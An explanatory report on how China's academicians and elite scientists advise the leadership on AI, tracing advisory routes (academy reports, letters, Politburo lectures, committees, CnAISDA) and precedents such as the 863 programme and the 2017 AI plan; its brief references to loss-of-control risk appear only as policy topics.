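# Academicians and elite scientists as advisers to China's leaders on AI

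## Who are China's academicians, and who decides on AI at the top?

China's leaders take advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from a small group of senior scientists. Many are academicians (*yuanshi*), who are elected for life to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Academician is the country's highest scientific title. The best known in AI are Gao Wen, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. All three have publicly discussed the dangers of very advanced AI. Their private advice to the leadership is mostly secret, and the public record gives two different impressions of it.

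In 2018 Gao lectured on AI to the Politburo, the body of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders that Xi Jinping heads. Three years later he co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Gao and his co-authors argued that if such a system improved itself until it far surpassed human minds, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*).

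In April 2025 the Politburo held another study session on AI. At these sessions an expert usually lectures and then Xi speaks. The lecturer this time was Zheng Nanning, an academician of the engineering academy. The state news agency Xinhua put self-reliance in the headline of its readout, the official news report that is usually the only public record of a closed meeting. In Geopolitechs' English version, *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, Xi spends most of his remarks on advanced chips, basic software, data, talent and industry, and turns to risk near the end. Xinhua said that Zheng made policy recommendations but did not report what they were.

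The scientists may be bringing the leadership warnings, arguments for national strength, or both. Gao lectured to the Politburo in 2018 and wrote his paper in 2021, so the paper may not reflect what he told the Politburo.

### Two ways of talking about AI, and one awkward word

Frontier risk is the danger of very large harm from the most capable AI systems. The harm can come from misuse, as when a terrorist group uses a model to shut down a power grid, or from loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Yao, Zhang and other scientists covered both in an April 2026 statement, which they drew up in London at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. The statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Its signatories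 predicted that groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they placed loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems among the risks further ahead.

In the competitiveness framing, AI is mainly a contest in which China must catch up, lead or become self-reliant. Most of the April 2025 readout fits this framing. Xi admits that China has shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies, and wants it to "seize the initiative".

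A person can fear losing control of AI and also want China to make its own chips, and some proposals serve both aims. For example, the London signatories asked each leading AI jurisdiction to build its own capacity to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Both safety researchers and officials who dislike depending on American tests would welcome that.

The sorting is harder in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Near the end of the April 2025 readout, Xi calls for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems, "ensuring that AI development remains safe [*anquan*], reliable, and under effective control". An engineer could read this as a demand for systems that do not malfunction or escape their operators, a security official as a demand for AI that no foreign power can tamper with or cut off, and a censor as a demand for chatbots that do not produce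 forbidden political content. Senior leaders have repeated the phrase for years, and Sheehan judges that in its earlier uses the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology.

The word "control" is also an unreliable guide to what Xi meant. Earlier in the same readout, he asks for "independent, controllable" hardware and software, where the word refers to supply chains. The references to early warning and emergency response in the later sentence suggest that he also had accidents or attacks in mind, but they don't show that he was thinking of loss of control in Yao and Zhang's sense.

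Scholars and policy advisers also like to quote an old Party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The word for "security" is again *anquan*, used here to argue for faster development.

### The two academies

The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs a large network of research institutes and a system of higher education. It also contains an honorary society, the Academic Divisions. Only the society's members are academicians. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which the state founded in the 1990s, is an honorary and advisory body.

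The figures below are from the most recent election, in November 2025. The membership totals come from *Science, engineering academies add members* (Wang, 2025), and the numbers of candidates come from *China Announces Qualified Candidate List for 2025 Academician Selection* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025).

| | Academy of Sciences | Academy of Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese academicians | 908 | 1,002 |
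| Foreign academicians | 173 | 148 |
| Qualified candidates in 2025 | 639 | 660 |
| New Chinese academicians in 2025 | 73 | 71 |
| New foreign academicians in 2025 | 27 | 24 |

Some people belong to both academies, so China has somewhat fewer than 1,910 academicians of its own. Few of them work on AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) placed 11 of its 73 new members in its information technology division, which covers far more than AI.

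Members of both academies elect new members by secret ballot every two years. Candidates need two-thirds of the votes to join the Academy of Sciences and more than half to join the engineering academy. In 2025, about one in nine qualified candidates was elected. In 2014, the two academies stopped governments, universities and companies from nominating candidates, leaving nominations to sitting members and academic groups, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Think-tanks Cut Administrative Interference* (2014). The Academy of Sciences then excluded officials from its 2015 election.

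So an academician has, at a minimum, convinced many other scientists, though the state's priorities still shape who is elected. Xinhua's *China's leading academic institutions announce 144 new academicians* (2025) presented the latest election as evidence of the country's focus on researchers in strategically important fields. The engineering academy's new members include leaders of major defence projects and people from the battery maker CATL and the carmaker BYD.

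Academicians receive medical care, travel and other working benefits on the level of a vice-minister's, and they have a duty to advise. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Members* describes the academy's Academic Divisions as a national think tank to the government. The Chinese Academy of Engineering sets out its own duties in much more detail in *中国工程院院士科技咨询工作管理规定* (2025), its current regulations on academicians' advisory work. Under the regulations, the central budget pays for this work, which is meant to serve decisions by central, local and industry authorities. The academy should run "moderately ahead" of those decisions and do forward-looking studies.

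The Party leads each academy from inside through a Party group, a committee of senior Party members. In the engineering academy, this group approves the important rules on advisory projects and the yearly spending plan. Under the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *中国工程院科技战略咨询项目管理办法* (2025), a companion set of rules, the academy's divisions also carry out studies and evaluations that the Party group assigns. Hou Jianguo has held both top posts in the Academy of Sciences. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第三次全体会议举行* records that Hou, its president, was also secretary of its Party group when he briefed staff on the decisions of a major Party meeting in 2024. *Academicians pledge to advance scientific innovation* (Li and Li, 2025) reports that when he handed certificates to the new academicians in December 2025, he told them that the title was a mission as well as an honour, and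 that the mission was self-reliance in science and national rejuvenation.

Academicians also face limits on what they may say in public. A conduct code that the Academy of Sciences issued in 2023 forbids them to voice academic opinions outside their own fields, according to China Daily and Sixth Tone (*China's Top Science Body to Experts*). The code should not stop a computer scientist like Yao from talking about AI, but a physicist or biologist who wanted to warn about it would be at more risk of breaking it. The academy also revokes the title of anyone who harms the national interest and breaks the law, under a rule described in its *China Urges Academicians to Observe Laws, Ethics* (2016).

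An academician's formal advice is therefore state work, funded by the state and supervised by the Party, but it need not be flattery. The engineering academy's regulations call for studies that run ahead of policy, and a warning about a technology that does not yet exist would seem to qualify. But the Party group controls much of the agenda, and a scientist who wants to be useful has good reason to frame a warning in terms of national goals.

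### Gao, Yao, Zhang and the advisers without the title

Gao Wen is a computer scientist known for his work on video compression. He joined the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 2011. He has directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, a large state-backed research centre in Shenzhen, and served as a dean at Peking University. He also sits on several high-level government advisory bodies for science and technology.

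Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and spent thirty years at leading American universities. In 2004 he moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he set up the "Yao Class", a tiny and very selective programme whose graduates have founded some of China's leading AI start-ups. He was at first a foreign academician of the Academy of Sciences, the status for members with foreign citizenship, and became a full academician in 2017 after giving up his American citizenship. Xi answered a letter from him in 2024, and the reply soon became part of the political reading that universities give their staff. Hebei University of Technology's *2024 年政治理论学习参考资料汇编* (2024) lists it third, ahead of an article by Xi.

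Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before becoming founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). As a foreign academician of the engineering academy, he can make suggestions to it but cannot vote in its elections. He and Yao started IDAIS with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

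Experts can have influence without being academicians. Neither Xue Lan nor Zeng Yi is known to be one. Xue, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Zeng, who works on AI ethics, is a researcher at an Academy of Sciences institute, and foreign reports sometimes confuse working for the academy with being elected to it.

### Who decides

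Xi and the Politburo have final authority on AI. They set the general line, and the ministries work from it. Officials must act on even a vague sentence from Xi in a readout, so people read these texts closely.

In 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which sits beneath the Politburo, to bring science policy under the Party's direct leadership. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, as its head. The commission ranks above the ministries on science, but it publishes very little, so outsiders know almost nothing about what it has discussed on AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the Party's general line into national plans and regulations.

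Two bodies with different concerns handle much of the detail of AI policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology deals with research and research ethics, and serves as the commission's office. In 2021 its governance expert committee issued a set of ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the Party's main internet regulator, wrote the country's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules require companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan found that the purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights, not to address extreme risks.

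A warning about loss of control could thus persuade the science ministry but matter little to the internet regulator. Sheehan adds that several parts of the state are competing to lead on AI governance. The official hierarchy is public, but which of these bodies listens to which scientist is mostly guesswork.

### Why professors get a hearing

Sheehan argues that senior academics have more influence than company heads on Chinese AI policy. He studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, using Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. He says Chinese business leaders are less willing and less able to shape public debate than technology executives in the United States, who often dominate it. Academics, by his account, tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as policy develops.

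This is an expert's judgement. Sheehan does not count committee seats or cite a case in which a professor prevailed over an executive. The evidence that can be checked is mostly consistent with his view. A professor chairs the science ministry's AI governance committee, and both Gao and Zheng held research posts when they gave their Politburo lectures.

Some later evidence points the other way. In April 2025 Xi called for an innovation system led by companies, which Geopolitechs considers the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of the idea. Xi was talking about who should do the research, not who should advise on it. Still, the companies that build the most capable models will know things about them that a university professor does not, and leaders who want companies to lead will presumably want to hear from them. Academicians and company executives also overlap more than this contrast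 implies, since the engineering academy now elects people from private companies and Zhang used to run one.

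## By what routes can a scientist's view reach the Politburo?

Scientists can reach China's leaders through academy reports, letters, lectures, expert committees, state laboratories and the Party press. Some scientists also sit on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body whose members can submit policy proposals. Most of these routes lead to a ministry or to one leader's office, and staff along the way decide how far a paper gets. The engineering academy's route is the easiest to describe because the academy publishes a yearly count of its reports to the leadership.

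### How an academy report travels

Suppose an academician in the Chinese Academy of Engineering wants the state to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities before companies release them. Under the academy's project rules, she would start with its yearly list of topics. The academy's consulting committee compiles the list from tasks handed down by the Central Committee and the State Council, topics picked by the academy's Party group, and suggestions from ministries and academicians. A study can therefore start with a scientist or with the people who will read it.

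She then needs colleagues, because a "major" project normally takes at least ten academicians from at least three of the academy's nine divisions, and a smaller "key" project takes at least five. An academician usually leads, but a senior expert without the title may lead a project in a new field, and AI safety might count as one.

Her division reviews the application, the consulting committee examines the result, and the Party group makes the final decision. The academy's strategy centre, 中国工程院战略咨询中心 (2025), which opened in 2009, handles much of the administration and does its own research.

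A major project then runs for one to two years, which is slow for AI. The Party group can approve urgent projects to deal with emergencies or to carry out central decisions. In its accounts for 2025, the engineering academy, 中国工程院 (2026), reported that it had started a batch of these at short notice to follow up a Party plenum.

At the end of a project, the team writes a full report and a short version of about 3,000 Chinese characters, roughly 2,000 words in English. A major project must also produce at least one paper for the Central Committee and the State Council, which is usually sent to them in one of two internal series, *Academician Proposals* or *Academy Information*. A key project can address a ministry or a provincial government instead.

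Outsiders can't see the next stage, but the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council handle the leaders' paperwork, so they presumably decide which leaders receive the paper. A leader who thinks it deserves attention may add a *pishi*, a handwritten instruction telling officials to study the paper or act on it. This gives a ministry a task from above, when it could otherwise have ignored the paper as a professor's opinion. Under the academy's rules, project teams and their host institutions should actively seek such instructions or get ministries to adopt their findings.

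In this example, a leader might tell the science ministry to study model testing, and the ministry might later draft a standard or fund a research programme. The resulting document need not mention the academician. The Chinese Academy of Engineering allows only cautious, limited publication of project results, and its regulations on advisory work normally give it the copyright. The academician might publish a journal article from the unclassified part, but its readers couldn't tell whether any leader had seen the original report. Nobody outside the system seems to have publicly traced a real AI report through all these steps.

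### 440 reports and 78 responses

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (中国工程院) says it sent 440 reports to the Central Committee and the State Council in 2025, including 87 *Academician Proposals* and 274 issues of *Academy Information*. The remaining 79 presumably belong to a third series, for national think-tank reports. According to the academy, central leaders adopted or wrote instructions on 78 of the papers in the first two series, a little over one in five.

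That is a high rate if each response meant a leader had read the paper closely and wanted action, but the accounts don't show this. "Central leaders" may include people outside the Politburo. The academy names neither the leaders nor the reports, and it doesn't break the total down by subject. Its members work on everything from mining to food, so the 78 could include a dozen papers on AI or none. The academy also had a reason to count generously, because it compiled these figures to show that it had spent its budget well.

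According to the accounts, the academy had planned to submit at least 240 reports and lost marks in its own assessment for exceeding that target by so much. It explained that it had been answering requests for papers from the two general offices and from ministries, and deepening existing studies to follow up major Party meetings. So some of the 440 reports began with a question from a leader's staff. A scientist answering a question about chip supply has little room to bring up loss of control, although officials could also ask about an AI accident that had frightened them.

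The Chinese Academy of Engineering spent about 501 million yuan on its think-tank programme in 2025, and its 2026 budget provides about 472 million in new money (中国工程院, 2026). Most of it pays for academicians' advisory work, though the programme also covers journals and a data service.

Foreign academicians such as Zhang play a smaller part in this system. In 2025 five of them worked with twelve Chinese academicians on six new international advisory projects. The topics the academy listed were industrial uses of the metaverse, nutrition, the oceans, energy policy and Chinese medicine. Nothing in these projects suggests that Zhang advised on AI, though Zhang may have done so by other means.

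### Letters and lectures

A scientist can bypass the academy by writing directly to a leader. The leader's staff decide whether to pass the letter on, and only the leader needs to be convinced. The most famous example is the letter on high technology that four scientists sent to Deng Xiaoping in 1986. Most such letters stay out of the public record unless the leader wants them known.

In 2024, state media published Xi's reply to a letter from Yao. The exchange shows that Yao has Xi's respect and can get a letter to him, but not that Xi has taken his advice on risk. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the reply as praise for Yao's scientific work. Yao has also trained many of China's best AI researchers, which is another possible reason for the reply. An anonymous analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China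 and technology, reads a lot into the reply by counting it among the signs that Xi listens to scientists who worry about AI.

A Politburo study session puts a scientist in front of all the top leaders at once, but the scientist can't ask for one. The general secretary's priorities determine the topic. Party officials then choose the speaker and, according to ChinaTalk, work with him on the lecture until it suits those priorities. One professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said he had prepared for more than three months. A speaker can go through three dress rehearsals before the session, which lasts about two hours.

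So a lecturer is unlikely to surprise anyone in the room. The anonymous analyst thinks that the sessions mainly settle and broadcast the leader's existing views, and that the Party picks experts who will say what Xi expects. This may be too simple, because officials who spend three months preparing a lecture with a scientist have time to learn from him. What they learn could affect the remarks they draft for Xi, though the published readout would not show it.

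The effect of Xi's own words is easier to trace. The industry ministry's 2021 blockchain guidelines quoted remarks he made at the end of a 2019 study session on the subject. This is a documented path from a study session to ministry policy, but it starts with Xi's remarks rather than with what the lecturer told him.

Lectures to larger political bodies are a more open but less direct route to the leadership. Sun Ninghui, an academician who works on high-performance computing, lectured on AI to the standing committee of the national legislature in April 2024, and the legislature published his text. In May 2025 Zhou Zhihua, a vice-president of Nanjing University, spoke at the CPPCC about AI and training talent. Three of the body's vice-chairmen and more than 700 other people, including students, attended, according to the CPPCC National Committee's *CPPCC science lecture focuses on AI development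 and talent cultivation* (2025). The organisers called it a science popularisation lecture. Speakers seem very unlikely to use such an occasion to tell the leadership something it doesn't want to hear.

The leaders do most of the talking at the academies' own assemblies. Xi addressed the two academies at a joint opening with the national science awards, and Hubei Daily (2026) printed his speech on 9 July. He named AI first among the fields with major original results and complained that some areas still lacked original innovation. Academicians who heard the speech could infer what kind of proposal he would welcome.

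### The standing committees

Expert committees give scientists a more regular hearing than a letter or a single lecture. A ministry or Party body sets up the committee, chooses its members and usually decides what they discuss. Their advice goes first to that body, and officials are likely to report upward only the parts they find useful.

After the State Council published its national AI plan in 2017, the government created a strategic advisory committee for AI, headed by Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice-president of the engineering academy. The committee's job was to advise on carrying out the plan, which aimed to make China a leader in AI. Members could still raise dangers, since the plan covers safety and ethics, but they were advising on how to develop the technology, not whether to.

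Xue Lan's governance expert committee, to which Zeng Yi also belongs, deals with risk more directly. Its 2021 ethical norms are a clearer record of its advice than most advisory bodies leave. Outsiders can compare the norms with later laws and standards, but they can't see the drafts or tell which member asked for the sentence on human control.

Xue also has access that doesn't depend on this committee. Singer and colleagues call him an important outside adviser to the State Council, and ChinaTalk counts three Politburo lectures by him, the latest in 2019, on emergency management. With that record, he can presumably get a memo read between committee meetings.

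The National Science and Technology Advisory Committee reports to the Central Science and Technology Commission, which on paper gives the committee's members one of the shortest institutional paths to the Politburo. Very little is public about who they are or whether they have discussed frontier AI risk.

### CnAISDA

The newest body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety and advises the government. Unusually, scientists and policy experts pushed for it before the state backed it.

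Singer and colleagues reconstructed that history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, and several said so at a Beijing conference in June 2024. A month later, a major Party meeting called for a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role. Some groups claimed, on websites they put up, to represent the Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to CnAISDA's later Chinese name.

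The association finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. It brought together several of the competitors, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues argue that this spared the government from having to choose one of them.

Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying are among the association's leading figures, though its website didn't mention Fu. She is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now heads a security research centre at Tsinghua. The association's listed address and telephone number are also at Tsinghua. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, a Stanford analysis from just before the Paris event, found a website only in English and couldn't establish who, if anyone, led the group.

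CnAISDA's exact relation to the government is unclear. Fu wrote that the association had government support, and Singer and colleagues find the claim credible. They suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency, may have been the sponsor, but they couldn't confirm this. When they wrote in June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. The same team's later commentary, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, counts it among the world's AI safety institutes, which it defines as government-backed, but this doesn't identify the official who receives CnAISDA's advice.

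CnAISDA's influence depends partly on what kind of government support it has. If the planning agency sponsors it, Yao and Xue have a channel into the department that helps set the country's economic priorities. If the government only tolerates it because it is useful for representing China abroad, they may have gained little beyond invitations to foreign meetings. Singer and colleagues lean towards the view that Beijing backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, but think it may also have influenced Xi's language on risk.

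In July 2025 CnAISDA convened the session at which an industry alliance updated its safety commitments (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Five companies that had not signed the first version in 2024 joined. The updated commitments, which are voluntary, include assessing the risks of misuse in "frontier fields". Tsinghua AIIG, the university institute that co-hosted the Paris launch, has said that CnAISDA will continue research on evaluating frontier AI and promote safety standards. Such work could give CnAISDA technical findings to take to ministries, in addition to its members' reputations.

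### Laboratories, the CPPCC and the Party press

State-backed laboratories can already test whether a model might help someone build a weapon and show officials the result, rather than only warn of the risk as a professor on a committee can. The directors and their funders choose what to study, and the likely readers of their findings are ministries and the committees that write technical standards. Gao had this kind of platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory.

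Some of the results are public. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that models should not cross. Zhang and colleagues describe the red lines as covering biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, reported tests of fifteen code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One worry was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models.

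Findings like these are harder to dismiss than a general warning. But they are less independent than they look, because the laboratories depend on a state that wants Chinese models to succeed. Singer and colleagues note that the quality of the Chinese tests is sometimes unclear, and laboratories may keep the most alarming results for private briefings.

In the CPPCC route, a member writes a proposal, often for the annual session in March. Staff screen the proposals and send those they accept to a ministry or another responsible body, which has to reply, but no top leader has to read them. This route is fairly easy to follow from outside because members often publicise their proposals, as Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist in Beijing, has done with his on AGI.

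CPPCC members can also speak through newspapers. In September 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, asked five of them how people can stay in charge of AI. Xu Xiaolan, a senior figure in one of China's minor parties, wanted a platform to detect risks such as algorithms running out of control. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that AI agents should need human confirmation for important actions and that people must be able to interrupt them. Xu Lijin, chair of a robotics company, called for self-reliance in chips and operating systems.

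The Party's own newspaper will evidently print discussion of loss of control. But the editors chose the questions, and the first asked how to carry out the state's plan to spread AI through the economy. Only one of the five, Zhang Yunquan of the Academy of Sciences' computing institute, took part as a researcher, and he spoke mostly about sharing AI's benefits with other countries. An article like this shows officials which opinions are acceptable, and some of them may learn from it. There is no way to know whether anyone in the Politburo read this one.

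### Who gets asked, and what they want

On nearly every route, someone in the Party or the state chooses the topic, the speaker or both. This can weaken warnings even when the officials choosing aren't hostile to them. An official who needs a lecture on AI and growth will look for a scientist who can give one, and a scientist who spends the lecture on human extinction may not be invited back. Most advisers will expect this and adjust what they say, though this is an inference about their motives, since advisers rarely admit in public to softening their advice.

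The academy's Guangdong institute has put a similar incentive in writing. Its call for 2026 projects, 中国工程科技发展战略广东研究院 (2025), offers 1 to 2 million yuan for a major project and 500,000 to 1 million for a key project. Each project must obtain at least one *approving* written instruction from a serving Party or state leader, a ministry leader or a senior Guangdong official. A team fails to meet these terms if its report is correct but unwelcome and gets only silence or an angry comment. Under the academy's national rules, teams should seek written instructions but don't have to obtain an approving one.

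Advisers also have laboratories to fund. On the Guangdong institute's application form, from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, applicants tick the aims of their study. The options include changing the law and making the case for a new state megaproject. A scientist who recommends a megaproject in his own field may well be right, but the money could go to his colleagues or his own institute. Gao and other heads of state-backed laboratories have this conflict of interest whenever they advise the state to invest more in AI.

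The same interest in funding can also encourage a warning, provided that the remedy costs money. A scientist who fears loss of control can ask for a national testing centre, which his institute might get to run. He gains much less by advising the state to train fewer large models. If funding biases the advice, we would expect many requests for safety research and few calls for restraint.

Leaders are more likely to accept bad news from advisers they trust, and advisers earn that trust by being useful for years. A member of the engineering academy who has worked on national projects can raise a danger without seeming to oppose China's technological rise. A private report also spares leaders the embarrassment of a public warning.

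Zheng's selection in 2025 gives this reply some support. ChinaTalk reports that he had called AI a double-edged sword and noted that past technologies had caused disasters, and the Party still chose him. But "double-edged sword" is a mild phrase that Chinese officials use themselves. A case in which a trusted adviser told the leadership to hold back on AI, and it did, would be better evidence, but none is on the public record. Because so much of this advice is secret, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that scientists don't advise holding back.

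### The routes compared

The table ranks the routes by directness (how few people stand between the scientist and a top leader). The last column ranks them by how much outsiders can verify, with 1 the most verifiable. Both rankings are rough judgements, and CnAISDA's place is the least certain because its official sponsor is unknown.

| Directness | Route | Who starts it | Who reads or hears it | What outsiders can verify | Rank for verification |
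|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Politburo lecture | The general secretary and Party staff | The whole Politburo | Date, speaker and a summary of Xi's remarks | 6 |
| 2 | Personal letter | The scientist | One leader, if staff pass it on | Usually nothing, unless the leader publishes a reply | 8 |
| 3 | Academy report | Leaders, ministries, the academy or its members | Central leaders, if their offices select it | Yearly totals and the rules | 7 |
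| 4 | Expert committee | A ministry or Party body | The sponsoring body | Some members and published norms | 4 |
| 5 | CnAISDA | Its member institutions, with official support | Unknown officials | Public events, statements and some leading figures | 5 |
| 6 | State laboratory | Its directors and funders | Ministries and standards committees | Published tests and frameworks | 3 |
| 7 | CPPCC proposal | A CPPCC member | The ministry that must reply | Proposals that members publicise, and some replies | 2 |
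| 8 | Article in the Party press | The scientist or the editors | Officials and the public | The full text | 1 |

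## What have scientists persuaded China's leaders to do before?

The public record of three episodes is detailed enough to compare what scientists told China's leaders with what the leaders then did. In 1986 a letter from four scientists led to a national technology programme. In 2016 and 2017 the engineering academy helped write China's first national AI plan. In January 2020 a doctor told the leadership, and then the country, that a new virus was passing between people. Only the doctor was warning of a danger, while the others mainly wanted the state to invest.

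### Four scientists write to Deng

On 3 March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, urging him to respond to science and technology programmes abroad. The United States was working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence project known as "Star Wars", Western Europe had a technology programme called Eureka, and Japan had a ten-year science policy. Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, drafted the letter, which took more than a month to revise, according to *863计划*, an anniversary article in a Shanghai magazine (刘, 2019). The other signatories were the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun and Yang Jiachi, who worked on the automatic control of spacecraft.

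All four had standing with the leadership because they had worked on China's nuclear weapons, satellites or military optics. They also seem to have reached the leadership through a personal connection. In an often-repeated account, Wang Daheng gave the letter to Zhang Hong, a son-in-law of Deng's who worked at the Academy of Sciences, bypassing the ministries.

In their letter, the scientists argued that high technology determines how nations rank in power and that no country would sell China the technology that mattered. They warned that if China started late, it might fall behind and never recover. They also wanted to keep existing specialists at work to train the next generation.

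Deng answered in two days, writing that the matter needed a quick decision. His reply didn't yet commit any money. He told the relevant departments to seek advice and start planning at once, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*. More than 200 experts then spent about half a year working out the details, according to the Shanghai broadcaster Kankanews. The Central Committee and the State Council issued the programme's outline on 18 November 1986. The programme became known as 863 because the letter and Deng's reply both dated from March 1986.

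The leadership gave the scientists far more than they requested. During the planning, someone asked Wang Ganchang how much money the programme needed. After a long silence, he suggested 200 million yuan a year, according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). Deng and the central leadership approved 10 billion yuan in total. Spread evenly over the about fifteen years they expected the work to take, that was more than three times his figure.

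The money went to fifteen themes in seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, advanced defence technology, automation, energy and new materials. Biotechnology came first on the list, which surprised even biologists. Deng added the principle that the programme should combine military and civilian work but put civilian work first. The programme also helped later advisers build their careers. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in 2025, reported on its information technology work at a review meeting in April 2006, according to the science minister's speech there (徐 (2006), in *徐冠华部长在“十五”863计划总结汇报会上的讲话*).

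Most of these accounts are commemorative. Kankanews told the story in a series on Party history, and the Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* credits Deng's "strategic vision and resolution". Their writers have little reason to mention any officials who objected, or other people who had lobbied Deng for the same thing. The dates, the letter's authors and the outline of events in November 1986 are well established, but Deng might have acted without the letter. He had already called science and technology a productive force in 1978, so the scientists were asking him to fund something he believed in.

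### How "AI 2.0" became a national plan

The State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The next day Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, explained its origins at a briefing transcribed by the State Council Information Office (2017). He said that Xu Kuangdi and other academicians had proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016, and that the central leadership "quickly" adopted the idea and decided to draw up a plan. Xu is a metallurgist, but he had also been mayor of Shanghai and president of the engineering academy, so the leaders would already have known him.

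The science ministry then commissioned the academy to draft a strategy for China to lead in AI by 2030. At a meeting on 1 September 2016, the academy set up an expert committee for the project, then known as AI 2.0. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes the meeting and says the leadership had approved the idea. Pan Yunhe, the academy's former vice-president, led the study.

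Liu Yandong, a vice-premier, supervised the writing of the plan itself. The science ministry, the state planning agency and the engineering academy drafted it with other bodies, and several hundred experts took part, some from companies. The State Council and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Politburo, reviewed and approved it. The academy thus worked on the proposal, the background study and the final draft.

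Pan published the reasoning behind the proposal in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), an article in the academy's English-language journal. The article cites web pages he consulted in December 2016, so it came out months after the leadership had accepted the proposal. It is best read as a public version of the study rather than the document that persuaded the leadership.

Pan argued that earlier AI projects had failed because they didn't suit the information environment of their time. His examples included Japan's "fifth-generation computer", which cost 850 million dollars over ten years and produced no key breakthrough. The internet, sensors and big data had now changed that environment, he wrote, and demand from cities, factories and hospitals was driving research more than academic curiosity was. He recommended five directions:

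- learning from big data;
- "crowd intelligence", meaning problem-solving by large groups of people linked over the internet;
- "cross-media" systems that combine text, images, sound and video;
- hybrids of human and machine intelligence;
- autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles.

All five appear in the plan, as translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) in *Full Translation*. Some of the phrasing carried over as well. Pan wrote of demands running "from the macrocosm to the microcosm", and the plan describes demands taking shape "from the macro to the micro". Both begin their account of the field with sixty years of history. At the briefing, Li Meng explained the new generation of AI in terms very close to Pan's, including the claim that it could read, manage and recombine human knowledge. The officials dropped the label "AI 2.0", but Pan treated it as another name for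 next-generation AI in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*.

The state also funded research in these directions. A 2020 call for projects under its AI programme was organised around the same five, with only small changes of wording. This is the clearest evidence that the academy's study affected what the state did, because a different group of scientists would probably have drawn up a different list.

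### What the officials added

Pan wanted AI to help with China's urbanisation, health care, education and environment. The plan keeps these aims but adds much that isn't in Pan's article. It describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and a matter of national security. It calls for AI to support military command and decision-making, and for technology to be transferred both ways between civilian and military users. It also proposes using AI to track changes in the public's thinking and psychology to keep society stable.

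The officials may not have come up with all of this themselves. Pan was writing for foreign readers as well as Chinese ones, and the academy's internal study could have covered military uses that he left out of the article. The opening sentence, that AI will profoundly change human society and the world, does seem to come from the top leadership. It almost exactly matches what Li Meng reported from Xi Jinping's written instructions on AI.

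Pan's article gives no timetable. The plan sets these targets, with minimum sizes for the industry in yuan:

| Year | China's position in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and some technologies world-leading | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

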